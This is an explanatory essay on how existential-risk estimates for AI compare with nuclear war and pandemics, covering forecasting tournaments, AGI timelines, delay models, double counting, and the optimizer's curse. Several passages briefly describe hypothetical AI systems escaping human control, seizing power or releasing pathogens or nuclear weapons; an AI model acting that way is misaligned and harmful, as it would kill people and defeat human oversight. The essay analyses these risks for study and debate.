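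Nobody can know whether nuclear arsenals will exist in 10,000 years, so the calculation is not a forecast. It shows that a longer horizon does little to raise nuclear war in Ord's ranking unless the yearly risk is much higher than he thinks. The total reaches 10% in about 207 years at Sandberg's 0.051% a year, and in only 36 at Denkenberger's 0.29%. Both yearly rates are for expected loss, but the gap between 36 years and 10,500 still comes largely from the disagreement about a war's aftermath.

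### When the transition arrives

Besides asking about extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070, the tournament's final survey asked about extinction by 2200. It also repeated both questions for transformative AI, here a year in which world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar gives the full set of answers:

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
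|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

If nearly all the risk from AI by 2100 depends on AGI arriving by 2070, the superforecasters' medians imply that *q*, the chance of AGI arriving by then, is about 22% (0.225% divided by 1%). The specialists' medians imply 33%. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' view of the danger but now thinks AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2070 should therefore put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1% instead of 0.225%.

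The first row is about extinction caused by AI, but the other questions were about human extinction with no cause specified. In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. Some of the 1% they gave on the assumption of AGI may therefore come from nuclear war and other hazards, and AGI may add less risk than the table suggests.

Forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved a long way since 2022. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites a Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a much slower forecast from an expert panel. The median panel member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that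 AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The next table combines these dates with the 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe that Ord's figures imply. The nuclear column uses his estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century, counted from 2026 in every row but the last.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival | AI risk | Nuclear risk over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by October 2032 | 50% | 10% | 0.006% |
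| Expert panel, by 2050 | 40% | 8% | 0.02% |
| Ord, 2020 to 2120 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

If the Metaculus date is right, all of Ord's 10% risk from AI this century falls within about six years. On the slower forecast, most of it still falls before 2050. The choice of forecast greatly affects how urgent the problem is, but AI ranks far above nuclear war on either.

The same is true at the superforecasters' much lower estimate of 1%. If AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, it would carry a 0.5% risk of extinction, hundreds of times their estimate for nuclear weapons by 2030. AI's risk would fall below that nuclear estimate only if its chance of arrival were under 0.1%.

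These calculations make simplifying assumptions. The catastrophe might come decades after the AI that caused it, so even if the transition happened in 2032, the deaths wouldn't necessarily occur before 2050. The forecasts also use different tests. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could pass the Metaculus test without being as powerful as the agents Ord has in mind. A weaker system should have a lower *r*.

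An earlier arrival could also make the transition itself more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk would be 40% in 2032 and 22% in 2050. He describes both guesses as very uncertain.

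### Whether the danger passes

Treating AI as a single transition assumes that the danger largely ends once people have built advanced AI and survived it. McAleese makes this assumption explicit, arguing that total existential risk would probably stop growing after the first superintelligence, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the system would be able to prevent all the others. Bostrom (2026) is more cautious in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he also expects that a superintelligence with acceptable goals could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

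If that is right, surviving the transition would also reduce the other existential risks, so the risk from nuclear war would not keep accumulating for 105 centuries.

The assumption that AI poses a single dangerous transition is easiest to believe if one system gains such a lead that nobody can build a dangerous rival. But an authority powerful enough to stop everyone else from building AI would also be powerful enough to impose a permanent dictatorship, so it might replace one existential risk with another. Without such an authority, people would go on building AI, and each new system might pose an existential risk of its own.

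Bostrom accepts that there may be no particular moment at which anyone launches superintelligence, and that the process may instead be gradual and spread across many developers. He expects his conclusions about timing to carry over. For the total risk, however, it matters a lot whether the danger comes once or in instalments. If there are *n* generations of systems and each has a chance *g* of ending in catastrophe, the total is

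1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*

This is the formula for an ongoing hazard, with generations of AI systems in place of years. Ten generations with a 2.2% risk each carry the same 20% total risk as one transition at Ord's figure. If the risk per generation stays at 2.2%, the total passes 50% after 32 generations. The total stays limited only if later generations are safer than early ones, perhaps because people learn from experience or use trustworthy systems to check new ones.

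Advanced AI could also bring other transitions closer together in time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine a century of new technology compressed into a decade. The century to 2025 produced antibiotics and computers, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb, and governments had decades to adjust to them.

Misuse is another reason to think some of the danger would last. McAleese describes a worst case in which computers are so cheap and powerful that anyone could create a superintelligence at home. AI would then be an ongoing hazard much like nuclear weapons, except that billions of people would have access to it. He thinks the risk would be low if a well-funded laboratory had already built a safe superintelligence, but this again depends on whether the first system could restrain later ones.

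The conditional forecasts give a little evidence about whether participants expected the danger to pass. If AGI arrives by 2070, the AI specialists' median rises only from 6% by 2100 to 7% by 2200, which suggests they expected it to mostly pass. The superforecasters' median rises from 1% to 3%, which puts two thirds of the risk after 2100. They may have doubted that AGI would make the world safe, or expected its worst effects to take a long time. Because the question named no cause, the increase may also include another century of risk from every other hazard.

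### The dispute over a "time of perils"

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, makes a general case against expecting the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan used "time of perils" for the period when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. Thorstad uses it for the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, fall to a permanently low level.

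He is mainly interested in how valuable it is to reduce existential risk, and he starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century is worth the same amount *v* and carries the same risk *x* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *x*)/*x*

At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth four centuries, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer than that. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in either case, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

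The time-of-perils hypothesis changes this, because people who survive the dangerous period can expect a very long future. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth, in centuries, to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century for as long as the perils last:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
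| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk has the enormous value that some philosophers claim only if a short period of danger is followed by very low risk. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this is likely. He argues that if technology makes the present dangerous, we might expect more powerful technology to make the future more dangerous.

Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting the risk to fall. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but he finds little detail about how that would reduce the risk by a large enough factor. International unity, for example, would give governments a reason to protect everyone and not only their own citizens. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so unity could make the issue at most twenty times as important to their governments.

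The second reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model implies that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the hypothesis. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest estimated risks come from technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model's result also depends on societies allocating their resources optimally, but each country would prefer to let others pay for safety.

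The third is space settlement, which would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But natural hazards make up so little of Ord's total that removing them would hardly change it.

These are good objections, but Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. He says in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. So his case doesn't refute McAleese's assumption, but it removes most of the other support for it. Anyone who expects the danger to pass therefore has to rely heavily on what AI will be able to do and how it will behave.

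His critics also question the idea of a constant high risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that, even if the yearly risk of extinction is constant, it might be much lower than the 0.1% Stern assumed, and cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about a thousand years, and at 0.01%, about ten thousand. The reply also points out that most existential risks, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, so they would not cut off the future in the way the simple model assumes.

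Humanity's long survival implies that existential risk was low for most of the past, so if the risk is now 20% a century, it has already risen sharply once. That long survival is consistent with either a lasting rise or a temporary one.

Defenders can also accept Thorstad's doubts and still place a large value on reducing risk, since they need only some chance that the hypothesis is true. If there is a 10% chance of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 centuries. A sceptic would have to put the chance below 1% to bring that value under two centuries.

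Rejecting the time of perils hypothesis doesn't lower AI's place in the ranking. If AI posed a new 10% risk every century, nuclear war at 0.1% would never catch up. Nor would it catch up if AI made itself and everything else safe. An ongoing hazard overtakes AI in the long run only if the danger from AI passes and the other danger continues much as before, which requires AI to be safe but do little to reduce the other danger.

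### Delaying AI while other hazards accumulate

A high risk from AI is not by itself a reason to delay it. Delay helps if it lowers the risk of the transition faster than other hazards build up in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out the best time to stop waiting. Let *h* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, and suppose that the risk from deploying AI falls by a fraction *k* of its current level each year. People should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about

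*h* / (*h* + *k*)

With *h* at 0.1% and *k* at 10%, that is about 1%. Ord's estimates for every hazard except AI total about 9% a century, or just under 0.1% a year if the risk is evenly spread, so Binder's example is close to Ord's view. If the transition's risk starts at 20%, the best delay would be about 30 years. This would raise the chance of getting through both dangers from 80% to about 96%, after subtracting about 3 percentage points for the other hazards during the wait.

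The result depends on which hazards add risk every year. McAleese points out that Ord's ongoing hazards, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, together add only about 0.003% a year. A year of safety research that lowers AI risk by one percentage point would remove about 300 times as much risk as those hazards add in that year. He thinks humanity could delay AI for a thousand years without adding much risk if those were the only other dangers.

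Engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories are a much better reason to hurry, because together they pose an existential risk of about 8% a century. A safe superintelligence might help people through those dangers, so building it first could replace several risky transitions with one. But hurrying would leave less time to make the AI safe. McAleese prefers to slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, though he admits that this would take coordination that may be hard to achieve.

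He guesses that each year of delay would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. If so, delay reduces total risk, because all the other hazards together add less than a tenth of a point a year. The argument depends mostly on his guess. If extra time produced hardly any progress on safety, or if developers spent it making AI more capable and cheaper to build, waiting would only increase the total risk.

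In a 2026 paper, Bostrom favours much shorter delays because he considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people now have 40 years left on average and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, launching it at once would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Even when he allows for safety progress, the best delay is usually no more than a few years.

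Binder's formula shows why the two differ so much. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, which is 25 times the existential risk in Binder's example. Putting 2.5% into the formula raises the acceptable AI risk from 1% to 20%, the figure that Ord's estimates imply, so there would be no reason to wait. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that he has left the interests of future generations for later work, and counting them would lower the background risk to that of existential catastrophe.

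The people who decide when to deploy AI may not use that figure either. Binder notes that a government is likely to care most about its own survival. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a nuclear rival would accept an AI risk of about 9%, nine times what would be best for humanity. A safety technique that lowered the risk from 15% to 8% could lead it to deploy at once instead of waiting.

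## Which hazard to count when AI causes a war or a pandemic

AI could cause a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its risk overlaps with theirs. A war could start because two countries were racing to build AI, or because one feared that AI was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. AI could also help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, and a system that had escaped human control might use pathogens or nuclear weapons itself. An estimator could count any of these disasters under AI or under the older hazard. The choice can change AI's share of the total risk a great deal, and sometimes its rank.

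### Three ways to divide the same risk

In a hypothetical example, humanity faces a 2% chance of existential catastrophe from AI alone, 1% from pathogens alone, and 1% from pathogens that someone made with AI's help. At most one of the three can happen, so the total risk is 4%.

| How the estimator assigns the risk | AI's share | Pathogens' share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weapon | 50% | 50% | 100% |
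| By enabling cause | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| By how much risk would go if the hazard did | 75% | 50% | 125% |

In the last row, a world without AI would avoid three of the four percentage points, and a world without dangerous pathogens would avoid two. The AI-enabled pandemic counts in full toward both figures because removing either hazard would prevent it. This is probably the most useful of the three rows for someone deciding where to act, because a safeguard on an AI model and a safeguard in a laboratory might each stop the same attack. But the shares should not be shown in a pie chart, since they add up to more than the total risk.

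The removal rule also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the removed hazard. If half of the AI-enabled attackers would have succeeded without AI, removing AI would avoid only 2.5 points, and its share would fall to 62.5%. Similarly, an AI that released a pathogen might have found another weapon if it had lacked a pathogen.

Counting by weapon can leave almost no risk attributed to AI, although it looks simpler. According to Scientific American, RAND's team considered three ways an AI might cause extinction: nuclear war, disease and a heated climate. A strict count by weapon would put all three under other hazards, even if an AI had planned and carried them out.

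The total can also be wrong when different people estimate each hazard. If an AI specialist and a pathogen specialist both include the AI-enabled pandemic, their figures are 3% and 2%, which add up to 5% instead of the correct 4%. If each leaves it to the other, the figures are 2% and 1%, and the total of 3% is a quarter too low.

### What published budgets put under AI

Ord doesn't say in his table which rule he used. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe. Four were mentioned earlier (a system that seizes power, one that makes a terrible mistake, one that obeys a malicious owner, and one that upsets nuclear strategy). The fifth is an AI that faithfully serves the values people think they hold when those values are wrong. Aird then offers three readings of Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence". It might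 cover all five kinds. It might cover only some because Ord thinks the others negligible, though he would have to think them very unlikely, since his table includes a 1 in a billion risk. Or it might cover only some, with no estimate given for the others.

On the last reading, AI's full risk could be much higher than 1 in 10. Aird tentatively thinks that every kind of risk except the disruption of nuclear strategy may contribute substantially, and that none of these four outweighs the other three combined. If he is right and Ord counted only systems that seize power, the full risk would be at least 2 in 10. However, Ord may already have counted some of the additional risk under another hazard, since a malicious owner could use an AI to make a pathogen.

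In his 2024 talk, Ord discusses the possibility that AI helps cause a pandemic as part of pandemic risk. He treats language models as one more way biological techniques spread to less skilled people, so he seems to count the risk by the weapon used. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the same danger among the risks from AI.

The purpose of an estimate can determine which hazard to count. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a 5% chance that a severe engineered pandemic delays transformative AGI beyond 2042. A pandemic that the AGI itself released could not delay its arrival, so the estimate has to exclude such cases. But the paper draws on other people's pandemic forecasts, which may include them.

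The 2022 tournament has the same ambiguity. It asked for the chance that AI "will cause" extinction, and Hadshar reports that many participants had in mind a pathogen that an AI developed or released, by accident or on purpose. One team argued that armed forces tend to adopt technology they don't understand, and that using AI in strategic planning was making nuclear war more likely. Another pointed to the use of quite limited AI in fields that are already dangerous, including war and work with pathogens. So at least some participants included disasters that AI enabled in their answers on AI. It is unclear whether they left those disasters out of their answers on nuclear weapons and pathogens.

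Some specialists probably counted the same catastrophe under different hazards. Williams suggested that the biorisk specialists may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen. That catastrophe would then be included in both their 1% for engineered pathogens and the AI specialists' 3% for AI. Double counting may also help explain why the specialists' medians for catastrophe from each hazard add up to almost 24% when their median for the total is 20%, although medians can fail to add up even without it.

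In Ord's estimates, the choice of which hazard to count matters most for AI's lead over engineered pandemics. Suppose his 1 in 10 for AI includes every catastrophe in which an AI turns on humanity, and that in a third of them it would kill with a pathogen. Counting by weapon would then move 3.3 percentage points from AI to engineered pandemics and tie the two at 6.7% each, without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous anything is.

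### Present-day AI as a risk factor

AI can also raise the risk from other hazards without anyone using it in an attack. It would then be a risk factor, a term that Ord also applies to anything that leaves humanity less able to respond to a catastrophe. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war, but it could push the countries involved towards using weapons of mass destruction or funding the development of worse ones.

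Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI was already a risk factor in this sense, without being as capable as people. They focus on its effects on power and on information. For example, if governments believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, skimp on safety and invest in autonomous weapons, and the rivalry may draw money and attention away from other existential risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also discuss technology companies that have grown powerful enough to resist regulation, and governments that use AI to watch their citizens.

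They present this as a hypothesis and trace possible causes without estimating their size, which makes it hard to use in a risk budget. Even with estimates, a risk factor should not have its own line in the budget, because the disasters it leads to are already counted under war, disease and other hazards. An estimator could instead report how much lower the risk from those hazards would be without that factor.

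How much AI's influence matters therefore depends on which hazard it makes worse. If AI doubled Ord's figure for nuclear war, the sum of his risk estimates would rise by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points if it doubled his figure for engineered pandemics. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, doubling nuclear risk would instead add about seven times as much as doubling the risk from engineered pathogens.

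### How much AI adds to pandemic risk

The evidence on pandemics is mostly forecasts, plus one experiment. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) reviewed the available studies and concluded that they did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. That conclusion applied to the AI models of the time, and the paper recommended more rigorous methods for assessing later ones.

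In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that large language models (LLMs) had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. By the removal rule, AI would then account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the risk.

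A group called Active Site ran a randomised trial to test how much language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, presumably because the models had helped less than they expected. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with AI now.

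The institute also asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought it would be twice as likely. This fits poorly with the claim in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skill and means to make one. The forecasters may have thought that skill is only one of the obstacles, or that most people who gained it wouldn't want to use it.

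The figures below show how Ord's estimates would change if AI raised the risk from engineered pandemics twofold or fivefold, assuming that his 1 in 30 for that risk left out AI's help entirely and his other figures stayed the same. Each share is a share of the sum of the listed risks.

| AI's effect on pandemic risk | By weapon: AI | By weapon: engineered pandemics | By enabling cause: AI | By enabling cause: engineered pandemics |
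|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| Doubles it | 45% | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Multiplies it by five | 31% | 52% | 72% | 10% |

If risks are counted by weapon, engineered pandemics pose as much risk as AI once AI's help has tripled the risk from them, and much more once it has raised that risk fivefold. Counting by enabling cause attributes the added risk to AI, which only widens its lead. So a report that AI has made pandemics far more dangerous could put either hazard at the top, depending on the counting method.

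Both multipliers come from questions about disasters much smaller than an existential catastrophe. On Ord's figure, Covid-19 killed more than 250 times as many people as the epidemic in the forecasters' question, and it was nowhere near existential. Helping novices may greatly raise the chance of a moderate outbreak but barely raise the chance of one that ends civilisation, if the latter needs skills that only a few experts could acquire, however much help people get. Ord also expected biological techniques to spread, so his 1 in 30 may already include some of the increase.

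### How much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war

There are arguments that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, but no comparable numbers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China to build very advanced AI would make war more likely in several ways.

Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which could tempt a government to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule this out. But the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate part of that decision, and a weaker country falling behind might want something similar. An adversary could also trick the AI, and officials might trust its advice too much even if they kept the final decision.

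AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger. A government can count missiles and aircraft, but estimates of what an AI system can do are often wrong, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One side might also fear that AI will let the other find its submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He may well be right, but in a crisis, a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent could still fire first.

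AI could most directly cause a nuclear war if one country attacked a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that this would happen. Officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not end the rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China and the United States might fight over even without AI.

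Such a war would fit badly under "unaligned AI", because the AI systems involved might obey their owners perfectly or might not exist yet. Counting by enabling cause would still assign the war to AI. Under the removal rule, the answer would depend on whether the two countries would have fought over Taiwan anyway.

The choice hardly matters in Ord's estimates, because moving all of his 0.1% for nuclear war to AI would leave AI's share at 53%. It could matter a good deal for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, where the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at 4% and from AI at 2.13%. If AI enabled slightly less than a quarter of those nuclear catastrophes, and the forecasters had not already included them in their AI figure, counting those cases under AI instead of nuclear weapons would put both risks at about 3.1%.

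### Whether AI could lower the other risks

AI might also make pandemics and wars less likely or less deadly, and an estimate of its overall effect has to subtract the risk it prevents. In the invented budget, suppose that AI speeds up vaccines so much that pathogens alone carry a 1% risk instead of the 1.5% they would carry without AI. Removing AI would then lower the total from 4% to 1.5%, so AI would be responsible for 62.5% of the risk instead of 75%. The other two rules would give the same shares as before, because they divide up only the risk that remains after AI's protective effect. If AI prevented more risk than it added, removing it would raise the total.

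Some of the tournament's participants made this point. According to Hadshar, one team argued that AI could just as easily make a nuclear first strike less feasible as more feasible, or have little effect on deterrence. The team also thought that AI might help people develop countermeasures to new biological weapons. But defenders, unlike an attacker, would have to supply billions of people, and the team noted that producing vaccines and antidotes on a large scale would still take time.

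Ord's hopeful examples support this reply less than they seem to, because he does not attribute the rapid Covid-19 vaccines or the advances in genetic sequencing to AI. His example of what AI has done for biology is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that raised the number of proteins with a published structure from about 50,000 to 200 million. He sees no direct effect of AlphaFold on existential risk, but he worries that faster progress in biology generally will leave people less time to foresee new dangers.

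The fivefold increase in the biorisk forecasts should, in principle, reflect both the risk AI adds and the risk it removes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic in 2028, and an expert who expected AI to improve detection or treatment by then could have given a lower answer. The median expert evidently expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. But the forecast covers only 2028, before most defences that AI might help to invent could be in use, and the balance may be different by mid-century.

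It is not even clear whether AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues say that advanced AI could help countries monitor arms-control agreements, make binding promises, and avoid the kind of misunderstandings that have nearly started wars. It might also make countries rich enough to have less to fight over. They consider the harms as well, and conclude that AI's effect on relations between countries is very hard to predict. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also expect AI to have many uses against existential risks, but they deliberately do not assess its net effect.

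## Whether ranking exaggerates the most uncertain hazard

A hazard can top a ranking because it is the most dangerous or because someone overestimated its probability, so the top estimate is more likely to be too high than one picked at random. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is a particular worry for AI, which comes first in most risk budgets and has less evidence behind its estimate than almost any other hazard.

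### How the curse works

Suppose two hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's future, and an estimator is equally likely to put each figure ten times too high or ten times too low. The errors can combine in four equally likely ways, and in three of them at least one hazard gets an estimate of 1 in 100. The larger estimate is therefore too high 75% of the time, although each estimate on its own is too high only half the time.

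The curse also biases the ranking towards the hazard that people understand least. If the estimator knows the first hazard's probability exactly and errs only about the second, the second hazard ranks highest half the time, and whenever it does, its estimate is ten times too high.

The name seems to come from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In one of their examples, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the effect shrinks as the true values move further apart. That makes sense, because a modest error can't make a poor option look better than a much better one.

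The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the choice itself may be sound, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate that led to it. For hazards, this means that a correction lowers the highest estimate if all are equally uncertain, but can change the ranking only if some are more uncertain than others.

When a hazard ranks first, it is reasonable to lower its estimate even without new evidence about the hazard, because an overestimate may have put it there. Similarly, builders who win a contract with the lowest bid have often underestimated their costs, and a sensible bidder allows for that in advance.

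### A simulation with a hundred threats

In June 2026 the blogger titotal, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, used a simulation to work out how large the curse might be for existential risk. It has three steps:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which high values are rare but less rare than under a bell curve. The minimum is 1 in 10 million and the exponent is 2, so threats ten times as dangerous are about a tenth as common.
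2. Multiply each probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, which puts about 68% of the estimates within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare that estimate with its true probability.

Across several thousand repetitions, the median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. The top threat typically looked like a 1 in 100 risk when its true risk was about 1 in a million. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI were 60,000 times too high, the true risk would be about 1 in 600,000.

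The result is so large because the errors vary much more than the threats do. The largest of 100 errors is usually about two and a half standard deviations, or a factor of about 100,000. The most dangerous of the 100 threats is typically only about a hundred times as dangerous as the least. A threat's place in the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on its error.

titotal then changed the assumptions, mostly one at a time:

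| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 60,000-fold |
| 10 threats | About 1,000-fold |
| 1,000 threats | About 1 million-fold |
| Errors one order of magnitude larger or smaller | About 100 times larger or smaller |
| Estimators put every threat 1,000 times too low on average | Still at least tenfold |
| Exponent of 1.5, errors of 1.5 orders | More than 100-fold |
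| Exponent of 3, 1,000 threats, errors of 3 orders | About 1 trillion-fold |

Raising the exponent to 4, which makes dangerous threats rarer, had little effect. The curse disappeared only when ten very unequal threats were combined with small errors and a strong bias towards optimism.

In another version of the simulation, which applies more directly to AI and nuclear war, half of the 100 threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were "speculative", with errors of two. The true probabilities for both groups came from the same distribution. In the median run, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI only 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. titotal doesn't conclude that Ord should put nuclear war first, since that depends on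 how certain Ord is of each figure.

titotal gives several warnings about the model. Nobody can check it, because nobody knows the true probability of any extinction threat. The power law is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The model also leaves out correlation. If estimators tend to make the same error about every threat, the curse is weaker, and titotal expects that including correlation would reduce the overestimate. The post is a blogger's work that no journal has reviewed, and its author thinks that people should still guard against all these threats.

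### Whether a hundred is the right number

Ord published about ten estimates, but titotal argues that the threats people considered and dismissed should be counted too. Someone may have used a rough calculation to rule out "grey goo", self-replicating nanomachines that consume all living things. A different mistake in that calculation could have put grey goo on the list.

This is right in principle, but a dismissed threat adds to the curse only if people could have been badly wrong about it. Estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, for example, are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 100. The effective number of threats is probably between ten and a hundred.

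Even with ten threats, AI would lose its lead if the other assumptions hold. The overestimate would still be about 1,000-fold, which would cut Ord's figure for AI to 1 in 10,000, a tenth of his figure for nuclear war.

### Whether errors are that large

The commenter dan.pandori objected that the choice of settings fully explains the result, because the model makes the range of threats too narrow and the range of errors too wide. titotal had based the size of the errors on how much experts disagree.

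The 2022 tournament gives the best measure of that disagreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) analysed the individual forecasts as yearly risks, which the table converts to probabilities of extinction by 2100. The percentiles exclude forecasts of exactly zero.

| Forecasts from all participants | AI | Nuclear weapons |
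|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 140,000 |
| Median | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4% |
| Answers of exactly zero | 7 of 163 | 10 of 161 |

Participants disagreed far more about AI than about nuclear weapons, so the curse should affect AI more. At the optimistic end of the answers, the estimated chance of extinction is seven times as high for nuclear weapons as for AI. But AI ranks higher under every common way of combining the answers. Its median and two kinds of average are six to ten times those for nuclear weapons.

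If the answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation would be about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI and 1.1 for nuclear weapons. The AI specialists' answers varied less, with the middle half running from 0.25% to 12%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. By titotal's rule of thumb, the overestimate would be about 40 times smaller with errors of 1.2 orders of magnitude than with errors of 2.

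However, disagreement is only a rough guide to error, because people who agree can all be wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that one person's early guess can become the respectable answer in a community, and that errors build up when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several steps. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. He didn't account for a candidate who survives one stage being more likely to survive the next.

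However, a group's combined estimate can be much better than a typical member's. If the 163 forecasters of AI risk had made independent errors, averaging their answers on a log scale would have cut an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude to about 0.13. If they had all made the same error, averaging would not have reduced it. The size of the curse therefore depends heavily on how independent the estimators' errors are.

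### Whether one early mistake could explain the agreement

A different threat usually ranks first each time the simulation is run. AI repeatedly ranks first in real risk budgets, which seems to be evidence that its place isn't due to luck, but titotal replies that the budgets aren't independent. An early overestimate could have spread from the people who first worried about AI to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, and from there to everybody else. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the greatest threat was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected by 2015. titotal suggests that if history had gone differently, people might now be debating estimates of the risk of alien invasion.

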